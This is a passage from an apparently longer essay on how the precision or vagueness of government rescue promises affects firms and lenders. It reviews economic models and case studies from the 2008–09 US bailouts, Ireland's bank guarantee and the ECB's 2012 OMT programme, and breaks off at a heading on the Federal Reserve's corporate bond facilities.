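A government may leave its rescue terms open because it doesn't yet know what is happening. Nosal and Ordoñez (2013), in *Uncertainty as Commitment*, argue that this uncertainty can make banks careful even if the government cannot keep a promise to refuse a rescue.

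In their simplest example, two banks each have some cash and a project that may run into trouble. Suppose each bank has $1 billion, a successful project pays $4 billion, and a troubled project needs another $1 billion to finish. The owners can spend their cash at once or save it for such an emergency. The chance is 20 per cent that only the first bank gets into trouble, 20 per cent that only the second does, 30 per cent that both do and 30 per cent that neither does. A healthy bank can take over a failing one and finish its project. Government help costs society $3 for every dollar provided, and healthy banks can claim it too.

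If the government can see which banks are in trouble, it lets the healthy bank deal with a single failure and steps in only when both are failing. A dollar of savings then pays off only for a bank that fails alone, so it is worth 20 per cent of $4, or 80 cents, and the banks save nothing. If the government could commit to never helping, a dollar of savings would pay off whenever its owner was in trouble. It would be worth $2, and the banks would save everything.

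Now suppose the government sees one bank fail and cannot tell whether the other will fail too. The chance that both are in trouble is 30/(20 + 30), or 60 per cent. If neither bank has saved anything, an immediate rescue is worth $0.8 billion to society on average. Waiting is worth $1.8 billion, because the other bank may turn out to be healthy and take over the project at lower cost. With these figures, the government waits unless the chance that both are in trouble is above 80 per cent.

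The first bank to run out of money therefore gets no help from the government, while a second one would. The bank with less cash runs out first. If each has saved half its cash, either can gain about $0.3 billion on average by saving slightly more, because it then won't be the first to run out. Its rival then has the same reason to save more, and the competition ends only when both have saved everything, as they would if the government could commit itself.

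The result weakens if luck also affects the order in which banks run out of money, since a little extra saving no longer guarantees that one bank will outlast the other. It weakens further if one bank is too large for any rival to take over. The government would rescue that bank even if it failed first, so smaller banks would need to be only slightly safer than it. Contracts that spread losses among banks can also do harm, because a bank with claims on healthy partners lasts longer, and the timing of its failure then helps show whether the crisis is general.

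The argument also requires that the government cannot keep the first bank alive with small loans while it investigates. Nosal and Ordoñez consider this realistic for a bank that has to renew its debts every night, but less so for a car maker or an airline. A frontier AI developer funded mainly by shareholders would probably resemble the car maker, so its managers would have less reason to fear being the first to need rescue. The model also gives no reason to hide rescue terms from banks, because the uncertainty in it is the government's, and the banks know exactly how the government will behave.

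### When lenders and managers guess differently

The borrower in the earlier example pays 120 basis points if lenders see no chance of a rescue. If the government says nothing about its plans, lenders might put the chance of a full rescue at 0.2 and charge 96 basis points, while the managers put it at 0.8 and act as if the cost of default were 24. If the true chance is 0.5, the fair charge is 60, and both groups are wrong by 36.

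A project that would earn 70 basis points above the safe interest rate is worth financing at 60, but managers cannot afford to borrow for it at 96. A cash reserve that removed the risk of default for 50 basis points a year would also be worthwhile, because it would save lenders and taxpayers a combined 120. But managers value the reserve at 24, so they will not build it unless lenders can see it and lower their charge in return. If the government leaves the chance of a rescue unstated, it can therefore stop a sound investment and discourage a sound precaution. If it published the true chance and everyone believed it, lenders and managers would both use 60.

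Vinogradov (2010) shows in *Destructive Effects of Constructive Ambiguity in Risky Times* that people with the same information can act on different odds. In his model, uninsured depositors choose between a safe asset and a bank, and only banks can make the risky investment. The regulator wants the money to reach that investment because it pays more on average. Many probabilities of rescue would achieve this, so nobody can work out which one the regulator has chosen.

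Suppose the safe asset pays 2 per cent, and the risky investment gains 20 per cent with probability 0.7 and loses 20 per cent otherwise, which averages 8 per cent. Bankers must bear part of any shortfall themselves. They bear half of it if the regulator closes the bank and all of it if the regulator rescues the bank, perhaps because a rescue obliges the owners to put in new capital. Vinogradov's formulas then give these deposit rates:

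| What people expect if the bank fails | Lowest rate depositors accept | Highest rate bankers will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Closure for certain | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| Rescue with a known chance of one half | 5.9% | 10.3% |
| Rescue for certain | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Policy unknown, and each group assumes the worst for itself | 11.4% | 8.0% |

If the policy is known, whichever it is, depositors and bankers can agree on a rate, and depositors put their money in the bank. If it is unknown, pessimistic depositors prepare for closure and pessimistic bankers prepare for rescue, each side's worst case. No rate satisfies both, so depositors keep their money in the safe asset.

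Constructive ambiguity blocks lending only when investment is risky enough. If the chance of the good outcome were 0.8 instead of 0.7, depositors would accept 7.5 per cent and bankers would pay up to 12, so lending would go ahead even with the policy unknown. The ambiguity can therefore seem harmless for years and start to block lending when conditions worsen.

Vinogradov would let the government keep a chance of refusing a rescue, provided everyone knows the odds, and suggests linking the decision to a public economic indicator. Lower penalties on bankers would also restart the flow of money. But his model leaves out moral hazard, the main reason for keeping rescue terms ambiguous, so he identifies a drawback of unknown odds without weighing it against any extra care they might encourage.

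Lenders can also raise their rates suddenly. Cukierman and Izhakian, in *Bailout Uncertainty in a Microfounded General Equilibrium Model of the Financial System*, assume that lenders have a range of possible probabilities in mind and act on the worst one. Suppose lenders to the borrower in the 120-basis-point example think the chance of rescue is between 0.7 and 0.9. They charge 36 basis points. If the government unexpectedly refuses to rescue another firm, as it did with Lehman, and the range widens to between 0.2 and 0.9, the lenders charge 96. The increase is this large because the bottom of the range has fallen from 0.7 to 0.2, while the middle has fallen only from 0.8 to 0.55.

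In Cukierman and Izhakian's model, an unexpected rise in this uncertainty raises interest rates and causes more defaults among banks and ordinary firms. Lending may stop altogether. But less uncertainty beforehand encourages firms to borrow more, which leaves them more exposed if doubts appear later. This result gives some support to constructive ambiguity, because people who had never felt sure of a rescue would have borrowed less. How far interest rates rise depends on how pessimistic lenders are. If they used the middle of the range, the spread in the example would rise only from 24 to 54 basis points.

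### Help that signals weakness

Firms may refuse a rescue even when it is certain to be available, because accepting would make them look weak. *Bailout Stigma* (Che, Choe and Rhee, 2020) models this with firms that can fund a worthwhile project only by selling an asset whose quality buyers cannot see. Suppose the assets are worth anything from zero to $100 million, with all values equally common, and each project would yield a $30 million profit. Buyers pay the average value of the assets on sale, so the price settles at $30 million and only firms with assets worth up to $60 million sell. The other two-fifths do not invest, because they would lose more on the sale than they would gain from the project.

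The government can revive such a market by offering firms a better price for their assets. But in the model everyone sees which firms accept, so when those firms need money again, buyers assume their assets are poor and offer less.

Strong firms can respond in two ways. In the first, some take the government's money once and then stay out of the market to avoid the lower price. Buyers become more suspicious of the firms that remain, and the private market shrinks further than it would have without a rescue. In the second, strong firms refuse help at first to prove their quality, as Ford did in 2008, and later sell at a good price. The rescue looks like a failure at first, but over both periods as many firms obtain money as if the government had kept recipients' names secret. A generous offer makes this better outcome more likely because it attracts so many weak firms that refusing becomes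 a convincing sign of strength.

Offering several programmes makes the stigma worse, because a firm's choice among them reveals more about the firm. Open terms could have a similar effect if each firm negotiated its own deal in public, although Che and colleagues do not study this case. A written trigger that covered every firm automatically should reduce the stigma, because no firm would have to ask for help. Like Vinogradov, Che and colleagues leave out moral hazard. That helps explain why they favour generous terms, while Eijffinger and Nijskens, who study how banks prepare for trouble, favour a penalty.

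### Where the models part

In the models of Freixas and of Eijffinger and Nijskens, banks know the odds of rescue but not the outcome, while in Vinogradov's model depositors and bankers have to guess the odds themselves. A central bank that says nothing also leaves people guessing the odds, unless they can work them out from its past behaviour or its interests. Freixas's argument therefore supports keeping rescue uncertain, but not necessarily leaving the policy unwritten.

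Both sides could in principle accept a lottery with published odds, if officials could be trusted to run it. Linking rescue to a public indicator, as Vinogradov proposes, would avoid the need for trust. A law might allow help only if the stock market had fallen by 30 per cent within six months. Rescue would remain uncertain despite these precise terms, because no firm could know in advance whether it would fail at such a time. Managers and lenders would see the same figure, and officials could not quietly change the result.

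The drawback is that such a rule could reward the copying that Farhi and Tirole describe, because it would help firms when many were failing together. However, Nosal and Ordoñez cite work by Bianchi concluding that limiting bailouts to general crises greatly reduces moral hazard. An indicator that firms could not influence would also be safer than one that counted their own failures.

Before a crisis, doubt about rescue can persuade firms to borrow less and keep more cash. Once a crisis has begun, firms have already made those choices, and new doubt mostly raises their costs or cuts off their funding. A government might therefore want to keep its terms vague until a crisis starts and then make them precise. But if it did this every time, firms would come to expect the precise promise, and the earlier vagueness would no longer make them careful.

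## American rescues of 2008 and 2009: vague and detailed promises compared

Between March 2008 and the end of 2009, American officials made some rescue promises in a few sentences and others in long contracts. Several times they followed a vague promise with a detailed one, to the same firms or to similar firms soon afterwards. These pairs are the closest thing to an experiment on precision from the crisis. But the promises in a pair usually differed in generosity too, and officials often knew more about the problem by the time they wrote the details.

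### Bear Stearns, the mortgage companies and Lehman

The investment bank Bear Stearns lost its lenders within a few days in March 2008. The Federal Reserve had no published policy on saving investment banks, but it lent $29 billion against a pool of Bear's assets so that JPMorgan Chase would buy the firm. Shareholders received $10 a share, a small fraction of their price a year earlier, while lenders lost nothing. Nobody promised other investment banks the same treatment, but their lenders now had a reason to expect it.

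For decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed about half of American mortgages, had an implicit government guarantee. As investors lost confidence in them in July 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for the power to lend to them or buy their shares. He compared this power to a bazooka, which he might never have to use if people knew he had it. Congress gave him the power until the end of 2009, set no specific limit on the amount, and let him decide when to use it and on what terms.

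He used it within six weeks. On 7 September the government took control of both companies, and the Treasury agreed in writing to cover any amount by which either company's debts exceeded its assets, up to $100 billion each. In return it received shares paying 10 per cent a year and the right to buy 79.9 per cent of each company. Both companies' existing shares fell by more than 80 per cent the next day. The average rate on a 30-year mortgage fell from 6.35 to 5.93 per cent within a week, according to Freddie Mac's survey.

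Lenders seem to have preferred the September agreements' written commitment of $100 billion to the unlimited power in the July law, but the agreements were also binding as well as more precise. They obliged the Treasury to help, whereas the law only allowed Paulson to. The Treasury also announced on 7 September that it would buy mortgage-backed securities itself, which would have lowered mortgage rates under either promise.

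The Treasury doubled the written limit of $100 billion within months, in 2009, and then removed it for three years, so the original limit was a poor guide to how much the government would provide. The companies eventually drew about $191 billion and paid more than $300 billion in dividends.

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, eight days after the government had protected Fannie's and Freddie's lenders. SIGTARP's *Extraordinary Financial Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011), an audit by the inspector general for the government's $700 billion rescue fund, notes that many observers thought this failure especially damaging because it showed the government might not save a large firm. The next day the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion and took about 80 per cent of its shares. Officials later explained that Lehman had lacked enough good collateral for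 such a loan, but they had not published that condition beforehand, so lenders had to infer a rule from a few cases that seemed to contradict one another.

### The guarantee for money market funds

Lehman's failure caused a run on money market funds, which hold short-term debt and aim to keep each share worth exactly $1. The Reserve Primary Fund had only 1.2 per cent of its assets in Lehman's debt, but its shares fell to 97 cents on 16 September. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Guarantees and Contingent Payments in TARP and Related Programs* (2009), investors withdrew $169 billion from funds that lent mainly to businesses and put $89 billion into funds that held government debt. Companies that relied on the business-lending funds for short-term loans could hardly borrow.

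On 19 September the Treasury announced a guarantee with unusually exact terms. It would pay if a participating fund's share value fell below $0.995 and the fund did not promptly restore it. The fund would then close, and investors would receive $1 a share, but only for shares they had held since 19 September. The fee was about 4 basis points a year, or 6 for funds whose shares were already worth less than $0.9975.

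The promise was also limited to a Treasury reserve of about $50 billion, which investors would share if claims exceeded it. The funds that joined held $3.2 trillion. If all of them had lost 3 cents on the dollar, as Reserve Primary did, the shortfall would have been about $97 billion, nearly twice the reserve. The actual danger was smaller, because much of the money was in government debt and the guarantee covered fewer holdings as investors moved their savings. No fund made a claim, and the Treasury collected $1.2 billion in fees before letting the programme expire in September 2009.

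The Treasury had first proposed broader cover, but the funds' trade association persuaded it to protect only existing holdings, so that money would not flood into the funds when the guarantee began and out when it ended. The Congressional Oversight Panel doubted that later investors understood this restriction. If they did not, the precise wording reduced the government's potential liability without changing what those investors expected to receive.

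Investors had other reasons to stop withdrawing their money. The Federal Reserve began lending to banks so that they could buy assets from the funds, and on the same day the Treasury proposed a large programme to buy troubled assets. So the end of the run cannot show how much the guarantee helped, let alone how much its exact terms did.

Officials also went beyond those terms. Investors in another of the same company's funds, which held government-backed debt, asked to withdraw 60 per cent of its $10 billion. The Treasury agreed to buy whatever the fund could not sell within 45 days, and in January 2009 it paid $3.6 billion for the remaining securities, slightly more than their market value. The Congressional Oversight Panel concluded that the Treasury had apparently done this to prevent a claim on the guarantee.

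### The October capital plan and the guarantee of bank debt

In October 2008 the Treasury committed $125 billion of capital to nine large financial companies. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, offered to guarantee new bank debt for about three years. Ireland had guaranteed its banks' debts two weeks earlier.

In *Paulson's Gift* (2010), the economists Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales estimated who gained from the plan. They measured the change in the market value of the banks' debt and shares over the weekend of the announcement, using credit default swaps to value the debt and adjusting for movements in the wider market. The combined value rose by about $130 billion. Taxpayers paid $21 billion to $44 billion more than the securities and fees they received were worth, so the net gain was $86 billion to $109 billion. Veronesi and Zingales attributed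 this gain to a lower risk of bankruptcies, which would have destroyed part of the banks' value.

Most of the gain went to bondholders, especially those of Citigroup and the three former investment banks among the nine. JPMorgan's shareholders lost, probably because their bank needed help least. But European governments announced their own bank rescues that weekend, and the Japanese bank Mitsubishi UFJ completed a $9 billion investment in Morgan Stanley. The estimate for Morgan Stanley's bondholders probably includes some benefit from that investment.

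The government improved the terms of the debt guarantee after announcing it. Under the first version, bondholders of a failed bank would have had to wait for a claims process before the FDIC paid. On 21 November the FDIC changed the trigger to a missed payment and promised to pay interest and principal on schedule. Goldman Sachs sold the first long-term bonds under the programme four days later.

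A clearer trigger probably helped, since bond investors want to know when they will be paid. But the new rule also promised prompt payment, which is worth more than late payment, and the government announced its rescue of Citigroup in the days between the rule and the sale. The episode shows that one badly chosen term can make a guarantee hard to use, but not what effect a clear promise by the FDIC to pay late would have had.

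Fannie's and Freddie's borrowing costs rose that autumn, after the FDIC gave investors an alternative by guaranteeing bank bonds outright. The Treasury supported Fannie's and Freddie's bonds only indirectly, by promising the companies capital. Investors may have demanded higher interest because of that difference, although they were also avoiding many other kinds of debt at the time.

By the end of September 2009 the FDIC was guaranteeing $307 billion of debt, about half the maximum it had authorized. It had earned $9.6 billion in fees and expected to lose no more than $2 million. By the time the last guarantees expired in 2012, it had collected $10.4 billion and lost $153 million, by its own count.

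A profit of this kind does not prove that the government charged enough. Suppose a guarantee has a one in ten chance of costing $50 billion. Its expected cost is $5 billion. A government that charges firms $3 billion for it will make a profit nine times out of ten, even though it charged less than the expected cost. The fees also do not measure moral hazard, which the Congressional Oversight Panel considered a real cost of the guarantees.

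### Citigroup

Citigroup received $25 billion of the October capital, but its share price fell from about $14 on 3 November to $3.77 on the 21st. In the last week of that period, the price of insuring its debt more than doubled and large depositors began to withdraw their money. Timothy Geithner, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told other officials that they would have to make it "really clear we're standing behind Citigroup".

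At 3.36 on Saturday morning, Citigroup proposed that the government bear every loss on $306 billion of its troubled assets, in return for $20 billion of preferred shares. Officials refused and made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which they announced late on Sunday, 23 November. In the final contract the government paid, in billions of dollars,

*G* = 0.9 × max(*L* − 39.5, 0),

where *L* was the total loss on the assets and 39.5 was Citigroup's retention. The Treasury would bear the government's first $5 billion and the FDIC the next $10 billion. Beyond that, the Federal Reserve would lend against the remaining assets, with no claim on Citigroup if they proved worth less than the loan. Citigroup paid with $7.1 billion of preferred shares and the right for the Treasury to buy ordinary ones.

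The guarantee was worth much less than its size suggested. Government staff had put the expected loss at about $37 billion, slightly less than the amount Citigroup had to absorb first. In March 2009 the asset manager BlackRock projected losses of $32.7 billion in its main scenario, which would have cost the government nothing, and $50.8 billion in its severe scenario, which would have cost it about $10 billion. An official at the New York Fed told SIGTARP that the deal worked by convincing investors that the government was taking the risk, "even though the risk really remained with Citigroup".

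On the next trading day, Citigroup's shares rose 58 per cent to $5.95, and the cost of insuring its debt fell from 460 basis points to 360. The same announcement included another $20 billion of capital, so the rise cannot be credited to the guarantee alone. Paulson and Geithner said afterwards that the main purpose had been to assure the world that the government would not let Citigroup fail. No contract contained that promise, but investors probably valued it more than the guarantee's formula.

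The contract, signed on 15 January 2009, fixed the loss shares but left the list of assets open. Citigroup's computer systems could not easily combine information from its businesses around the world. Officials also needed time to check each asset against rules that excluded, among others, foreign assets and those created after 14 March 2008. They did not settle the list until 17 November, 36 days before the guarantee ended. Until then, Citigroup could not be certain that a particular loss would count.

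Filling in this detail made the promise less generous. About $100 billion of assets left the pool and safer ones mostly took their place, so Citigroup's estimate of the expected loss fell from $29 billion to $19.6 billion, but its fee stayed the same. "We were getting less from the Government for the same pay," an official at the bank told SIGTARP. The government had also kept the right to raise the retention or the fee once the list was final, if projected losses were higher than expected.

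Outsiders could see little of this. In *Additional Views* (2009), Silvers, a member of the Congressional Oversight Panel, wrote that a lack of access had hampered the panel's staff in analysing the guarantee. SIGTARP later agreed not to publish the list of assets after Citigroup objected. Lenders can therefore be left guessing about a contract's value even when its terms are precise to those who sign it.

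The signed contract did not keep Citigroup's share price up either, despite its precise terms. The shares fell to 97 cents on 5 March 2009, seven weeks after the signing. According to bank examiners, investors saw the government's preferred shares as little better than debt and wanted more ordinary share capital, which absorbs losses first. The Treasury had already agreed on 27 February to exchange up to $25 billion of its preferred shares for ordinary ones.

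Officials had no written test for deciding which firms to save. SIGTARP found that they chose to rescue Citigroup as much on instinct and fear of the unknown as on objective criteria, though it found no evidence that they were wrong. It recommended that regulators set clear criteria before the next crisis. Geithner replied that nobody can tell which firms matter most until they know what kind of shock has hit, and that firms would change their behaviour to escape any criteria. His argument is a better reason to leave the trigger for a rescue open than to leave loss shares open, because officials reused the 90 per cent share from the Citigroup deal for Bank of America less than eight weeks later.

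### Bank of America

On the day Lehman failed, Bank of America agreed to buy the investment bank Merrill Lynch. Merrill's losses grew so large that Bank of America considered withdrawing, but it completed the purchase in January 2009 under pressure from officials. On 16 January the government announced $20 billion of new capital for the bank and a guarantee modelled on Citigroup's.

| | Citigroup | Bank of America |
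|---|---|---|
| Assets at announcement | Up to $306 billion | About $118 billion |
| Retention | $39.5 billion (final figure) | $10 billion |
| Government's share of further losses | 90% | 90% |
| Preferred shares as a fee | $7.1 billion | $4 billion |
| Contract signed | 15 January 2009 | Never |
| List of assets settled | 17 November 2009 | Never |
| Losses paid by the government | None | None |

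For an equal rate of loss, the unsigned promise to Bank of America was more generous than the one to Citigroup. If each pool had lost 15 per cent of its value, the government would have paid Citigroup about $5 billion, or 1.7 per cent of its pool, and Bank of America about $7 billion, or 5.9 per cent. But nearly three-quarters of Bank of America's pool consisted of derivatives, which are harder to value than the loans that made up most of Citigroup's, so the two pools' rates of loss might have differed greatly.

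Bank of America's shares closed at $7.18 on the day of the announcement, down about 14 per cent, while Citigroup's had risen 58 per cent after its deal. The precision of the terms cannot explain the difference, since at that point both banks had a short statement of terms and no contract. But Bank of America had just reported a quarterly loss and a loss of more than $15 billion at Merrill.

Bank of America and the government never finished the contract. The Baseline Scenario's economics blog post *more on bank of america* (2009) explains that officials had to check the bank's valuations and confirm that the assets qualified under the rescue law. On 6 May the bank said that markets had improved and it no longer wanted the guarantee. It argued that it owed only the government's expenses, because nobody had signed anything and the government had lost nothing. The government wanted the fees in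 the original outline, which allowed the bank to leave for "an appropriate fee or rebate" but gave no way to calculate one.

Bank of America and the government took until September to agree on a payment. They had to assume a size for the pool, so they removed $14 billion of assets that they had already agreed to exclude and half of the $42 billion still in dispute, which left $83 billion. They also assumed that the full guarantee would have lasted 5.7 years. On this basis the bank paid $425 million: $159 million for the preferred shares, $140 million for the right to buy ordinary shares, $69 million for lost dividends and $57 million for the Federal Reserve's commitment to lend.

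The terms of Bank of America's rescue did not set the price at which the Treasury could buy ordinary shares, an omission worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The Baseline Scenario's *Bank of America $4 Billion, Taxpayers $425 Million* (2009) calculated that the right to buy them at $7.18 would have been worth about $580 million by 22 September, when the shares had reached $17.61. The settlement assumed a price of $13.30 and also reduced the amount for the smaller pool and shorter period. Leaving the exit terms open did not stop the rescue, but it meant that the government had to negotiate the bill when the bank no longer needed its help.

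Bank of America's shares more than doubled while it had no contract, but this does not show that an unsigned promise worked as well as a signed one, because both banks' shares fell steeply until early March 2009 and then recovered with the rest of the market. Each bank also had $45 billion of government capital, and investors had good reason to think that officials would provide more if either came close to failing. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how signing a contract affects a bank that has no other support.

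Both banks wanted to leave government support for reasons that resemble the stigma in Che and colleagues' model. When Bank of America announced in December that it would repay its government capital, Citigroup feared looking weak as the last large commercial bank still receiving help, and proposed its own exit a week later. The Treasury had also worried about appearances from the start, and put the second $20 billion into Citigroup through a new programme partly because using an existing one would have identified the bank as a "failing institution". When the Citigroup guarantee ended, the government kept $5.2 billion of the securities it had received as a fee, according to SourceWatch's *Asset Guarantee Program*.

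### Geithner's outline and the stress tests

Geithner became Treasury Secretary in January 2009 and presented a plan for the whole banking system on 10 February. Supervisors would test large banks, the Treasury would provide capital, and a fund with public and private money would buy troubled assets. He did not say how the fund would set prices or how much capital banks would need. The S&P 500 share index fell 4.9 per cent that day.

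Many commentators blamed the fall in share prices on the details missing from Geithner's plan. Investors may also have hoped for a more generous plan, because newspapers had reported that the government was considering buying bad assets through a public "bad bank". The Senate passed its version of a large economic stimulus bill on the same day. The fall therefore reflects what Geithner left out, what he included and what Congress was doing.

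On 25 February the Treasury and bank supervisors published much more exact terms. Supervisors would test the 19 largest bank companies against two economic scenarios, one of them worse than most forecasters expected. A bank without enough capital to survive the worse scenario would have six months to raise it from investors. If it could not, the Treasury would supply the money in return for preferred shares, convertible into ordinary shares at 10 per cent below their average price before 10 February. The offer fixed the beneficiaries, the trigger and the conversion price, but the amount depended on the tests.

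The published terms did not end the panic at once. Bank shares kept falling for nearly two weeks, and the put spread that Kelly and colleagues used to measure hopes of a sector-wide rescue peaked on 9 March. Shares rose after Citigroup's chief executive told staff on 10 March that the bank had made a profit in January and February. On 18 March, the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy more than $1 trillion of additional securities. Either piece of news could have raised bank shares without any change in the rescue terms.

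On 7 May supervisors announced that ten of the 19 companies needed a total of $75 billion. Citigroup's share was $5.5 billion, and officials at the New York Fed later said that its asset guarantee had made little difference to its result. Nine of the ten raised what they needed without new money from the Treasury. The tenth, the car lender GMAC, received capital through a programme for the car industry. Nobody used the standing offer, which closed in November.

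*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino, 2010) examined how share prices reacted to the results. It found that investors had largely worked out which banks would need capital, but the size of the shortfalls surprised them. The tests therefore gave investors new information about the banks as well as a more precise promise. The $75 billion shortfall was also small enough for investors to believe that banks could raise it. If supervisors had announced a shortfall of $750 billion just as precisely, share prices might well have collapsed.

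Geithner could not have published these figures in February, because supervisors needed about ten weeks to produce them. But he could have published the procedure with the outline on 10 February. The fifteen-day wait for detailed terms was therefore avoidable, which makes it a better case for the value of precision than the three-month wait for results, although share prices give that case little support.

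### Car warranties

General Motors and Chrysler had depended on government loans since December 2008, and a bankruptcy could drive away customers, because people hesitate to buy a car from a company that may not exist when the car needs repairs. On 30 March 2009 the government promised to back the warranty on every new car that either company sold while restructuring.

Unlike the bank guarantees, the warranty promise was funded in advance. For each car sold, the fund would hold 125 per cent of the expected cost of warranty repairs, of which the company would contribute 15 points and the Treasury 110. Car buyers did not need to predict which firms officials would consider too important to fail. The Treasury committed about $641 million, and the companies repaid it in July, after successor companies had taken over the warranties.

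The effect on sales is hard to measure. General Motors sold about a third fewer cars in America in April than a year earlier, but so did Ford, which had no such guarantee. Without the guarantee, General Motors might have done much worse than Ford. On the day it announced the guarantee, the government also rejected General Motors' and Chrysler's recovery plans and forced out General Motors' chief executive, which could have frightened buyers as much as the guarantee reassured them.

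The warranty promise did not cover investors. General Motors' shares fell by about a quarter that day. When the company went through bankruptcy in June, its shareholders lost almost everything and its bondholders exchanged $27 billion of debt for a tenth of the new company and the right to buy more. The Treasury spent about $80 billion on the car industry and recovered about $70 billion. The Treasury had protected customers at almost no cost while leaving lenders with heavy losses, whereas the October plan for banks had mostly benefited bondholders.

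## Irish, euro-area, Federal Reserve and bank-deposit promises, 2008 to 2023

The American government could borrow whatever its rescues of 2008 required. Ireland lacked that ability but made a far larger promise relative to its size. In 2012 the European Central Bank (ECB), which can create euros, calmed a panic over government debt with a promise it never had to carry out.

### Ireland's guarantee of its banks

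On 30 September 2008 the Irish government guaranteed the debts of six banks for two years. According to *Information and Financial Crisis Policymaking* (Gandrud and O'Keeffe, 2016), the guarantee covered all deposits, including those of companies and other banks, and most bonds. It even covered dated subordinated bonds, whose holders normally lose money before other lenders do. The guaranteed debts came to €365 billion, almost two and a half times Ireland's yearly national income.

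The Irish state had published which lenders it would protect and until when, but ministers did not know how many of the banks' property loans would go bad. In October 2008 Brian Lenihan, the finance minister, called the rescue "the cheapest bailout in the world so far". Covering 1 per cent of the guaranteed debts would have cost the state less than €4 billion. By spring 2011 the bill had reached €70 billion, about 19 per cent of those debts and nearly half a year's national income.

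Gandrud and O'Keeffe blame conflicting advice. On 25 September civil servants in the finance department warned that Anglo Irish Bank could lose up to €8.5 billion, and that a smaller lender might lose €2 billion more than its capital. At the same meeting the financial regulator, which relied largely on the banks' own reports, said there was no evidence that Anglo was insolvent. In a phone call recorded that month, an Anglo executive told a colleague that he had told officials the bank needed €7 billion, that he had made up the figure, and that the bank really needed much more.

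In Gandrud and O'Keeffe's model, a prime minister wants to guarantee exactly what the banks' assets will turn out to be worth, but has to ask two advisers what that is. One wants a larger rescue than the prime minister does, and the other a smaller one. If their aims are far enough apart, the prime minister cannot believe either and assumes the crisis is an average one. For Ireland, Gandrud and O'Keeffe assume the assets could be worth between about 90 and nearly 100 per cent of their book value. The prime minister settles on about 95 per cent, although their true value is about 90 per cent.

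An error of five percentage points is small compared with Ireland's actual loss, and Gandrud and O'Keeffe chose which preferences to assign to the advisers when they already knew the outcome. Their evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the regulator believed what the banks said rather than bending the facts. In either case, the value of the written terms depended on the accuracy of the loss estimate behind them.

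The precise terms made it harder for Ireland to undo the mistake of guaranteeing subordinated bonds. Holders of these bonds could not demand their money early, so protecting them did little to stop a run. The expiry date also caused trouble, because much of the banks' borrowing fell due shortly before the guarantee ended in September 2010, and many lenders refused to renew their loans. By then, lenders also doubted that the state could pay its debts, since it could not create euros. In November, Ireland agreed to borrow €67.5 billion from European lenders and the International Monetary Fund.

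### The European Central Bank in 2012

By the summer of 2012 lenders were also charging Italy and Spain high interest, partly because they feared that both countries might leave the euro and repay their debts in a weaker currency. Such fears can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a country owes €1 trillion, renews all of it every year and can raise at most €50 billion a year for interest. If lenders trust the country and charge 4 per cent, it owes €40 billion in interest and can pay. If they expect a default and charge 7 per cent, it owes €70 billion and cannot pay, even though only lenders' beliefs have changed.

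On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, said that, within its mandate, the bank was ready to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. He did not name a country, a type of bond or an amount. On 2 August he said that the ECB might buy bonds outright. The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012), published on 6 September, set out the details of the programme, usually called OMT.

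Under these terms, the ECB would buy a country's bonds only if the country had accepted economic conditions from the euro area's rescue funds, and it would stop if the country broke them. It would concentrate on bonds with one to three years left to run. The ECB set no limit on purchases in advance. It kept full discretion over whether to start, continue or suspend them, so even these detailed terms gave no government or bondholder a right to purchases.

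The ECB also agreed to rank equally with other lenders. In Greece's debt restructuring earlier that year, it had avoided the losses that private bondholders took. Suppose a country owes €100 billion and can repay only €60 billion. If all lenders rank equally, each recovers 60 per cent. If the ECB holds €40 billion of the debt and is repaid first, the others share the remaining €20 billion, a third of what they are owed. Without the promise, every ECB purchase would have made the bonds still in private hands riskier.

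A limit could have weakened the programme in a similar way. If the ECB had promised to buy at most €200 billion of the €1 trillion in the example, bondholders would have had a reason to sell before the money ran out. But the American guarantee for money market funds in 2008 had a limit, and the run on the funds still ended.

Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2014), in *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of OMT Announcements*, measured how government bond yields, the interest rates implied by bond prices, moved on the day of each announcement and the day after. Adding the two days together gives these changes, in basis points:

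| Yield | Speech, 26–27 July | Possible purchases, 2–3 August | Detailed terms, 6–7 September | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2-year | −107 | −69 | −24 | −199 |
| Spain, 2-year | −120 | −87 | −27 | −234 |
| Italy, 10-year | −52 | +13 | −44 | −82 |
| Spain, 10-year | −66 | +28 | −77 | −115 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Other economic news explains little of the fall in yields. Altavilla and colleagues measured how much 151 types of economic release, such as inflation and unemployment figures, had surprised forecasters. After they allowed for these surprises, two-year yields still fell by 175 basis points in Italy and 209 in Spain. German and French two-year yields hardly changed. The falls did not reverse within five days of each announcement.

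About half of the fall in two-year yields came with the speech, when the promise was at its vaguest, and only about an eighth came with the detailed terms. This suggests that investors cared more about the ECB's willingness to act than about how it would act. But Spain's ten-year yields fell further after the detailed terms than after the speech, even though the ECB did not plan to concentrate on such long bonds. The September figures probably also understate the effect of the details, because the press had reported the main ones the day before. The German and French leaders made their own pledge to protect the euro area on 27 July, which may have contributed to the fall in yields after the speech.

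The ECB had already spent roughly €220 billion on bonds under a programme that began in 2010. In their conference slides, *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements* (Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza, 2014), the same economists estimate that its announcements lowered two-year yields by 162 basis points in Italy and 193 in Spain. The OMT announcements lowered two-year yields by more, although the ECB never bought any bonds under OMT. Ten-year yields, however, fell further under the earlier programme.

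Using a model, Altavilla and colleagues also estimated that OMT raised output after three years by 1.5 per cent in Italy and 2 per cent in Spain, with about a four in five chance that the effect was positive in each country. These estimates assume that the announcements kept two-year yields down by the full amount for all three years, which nobody can observe.

Draghi's promise could be unlimited because the ECB can create any number of euros, but courts might still have blocked it. Opponents challenged OMT in the German Constitutional Court, which asked the European Court of Justice for its view. The European court upheld the programme in 2015. The German court accepted that ruling a year later, but said that Germany's central bank could take part only under certain conditions, including that the volume of purchases be limited from the outset. By then markets had relied on the absence of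 a limit for nearly four years.

### The Federal Reserve's corporate bond facilities

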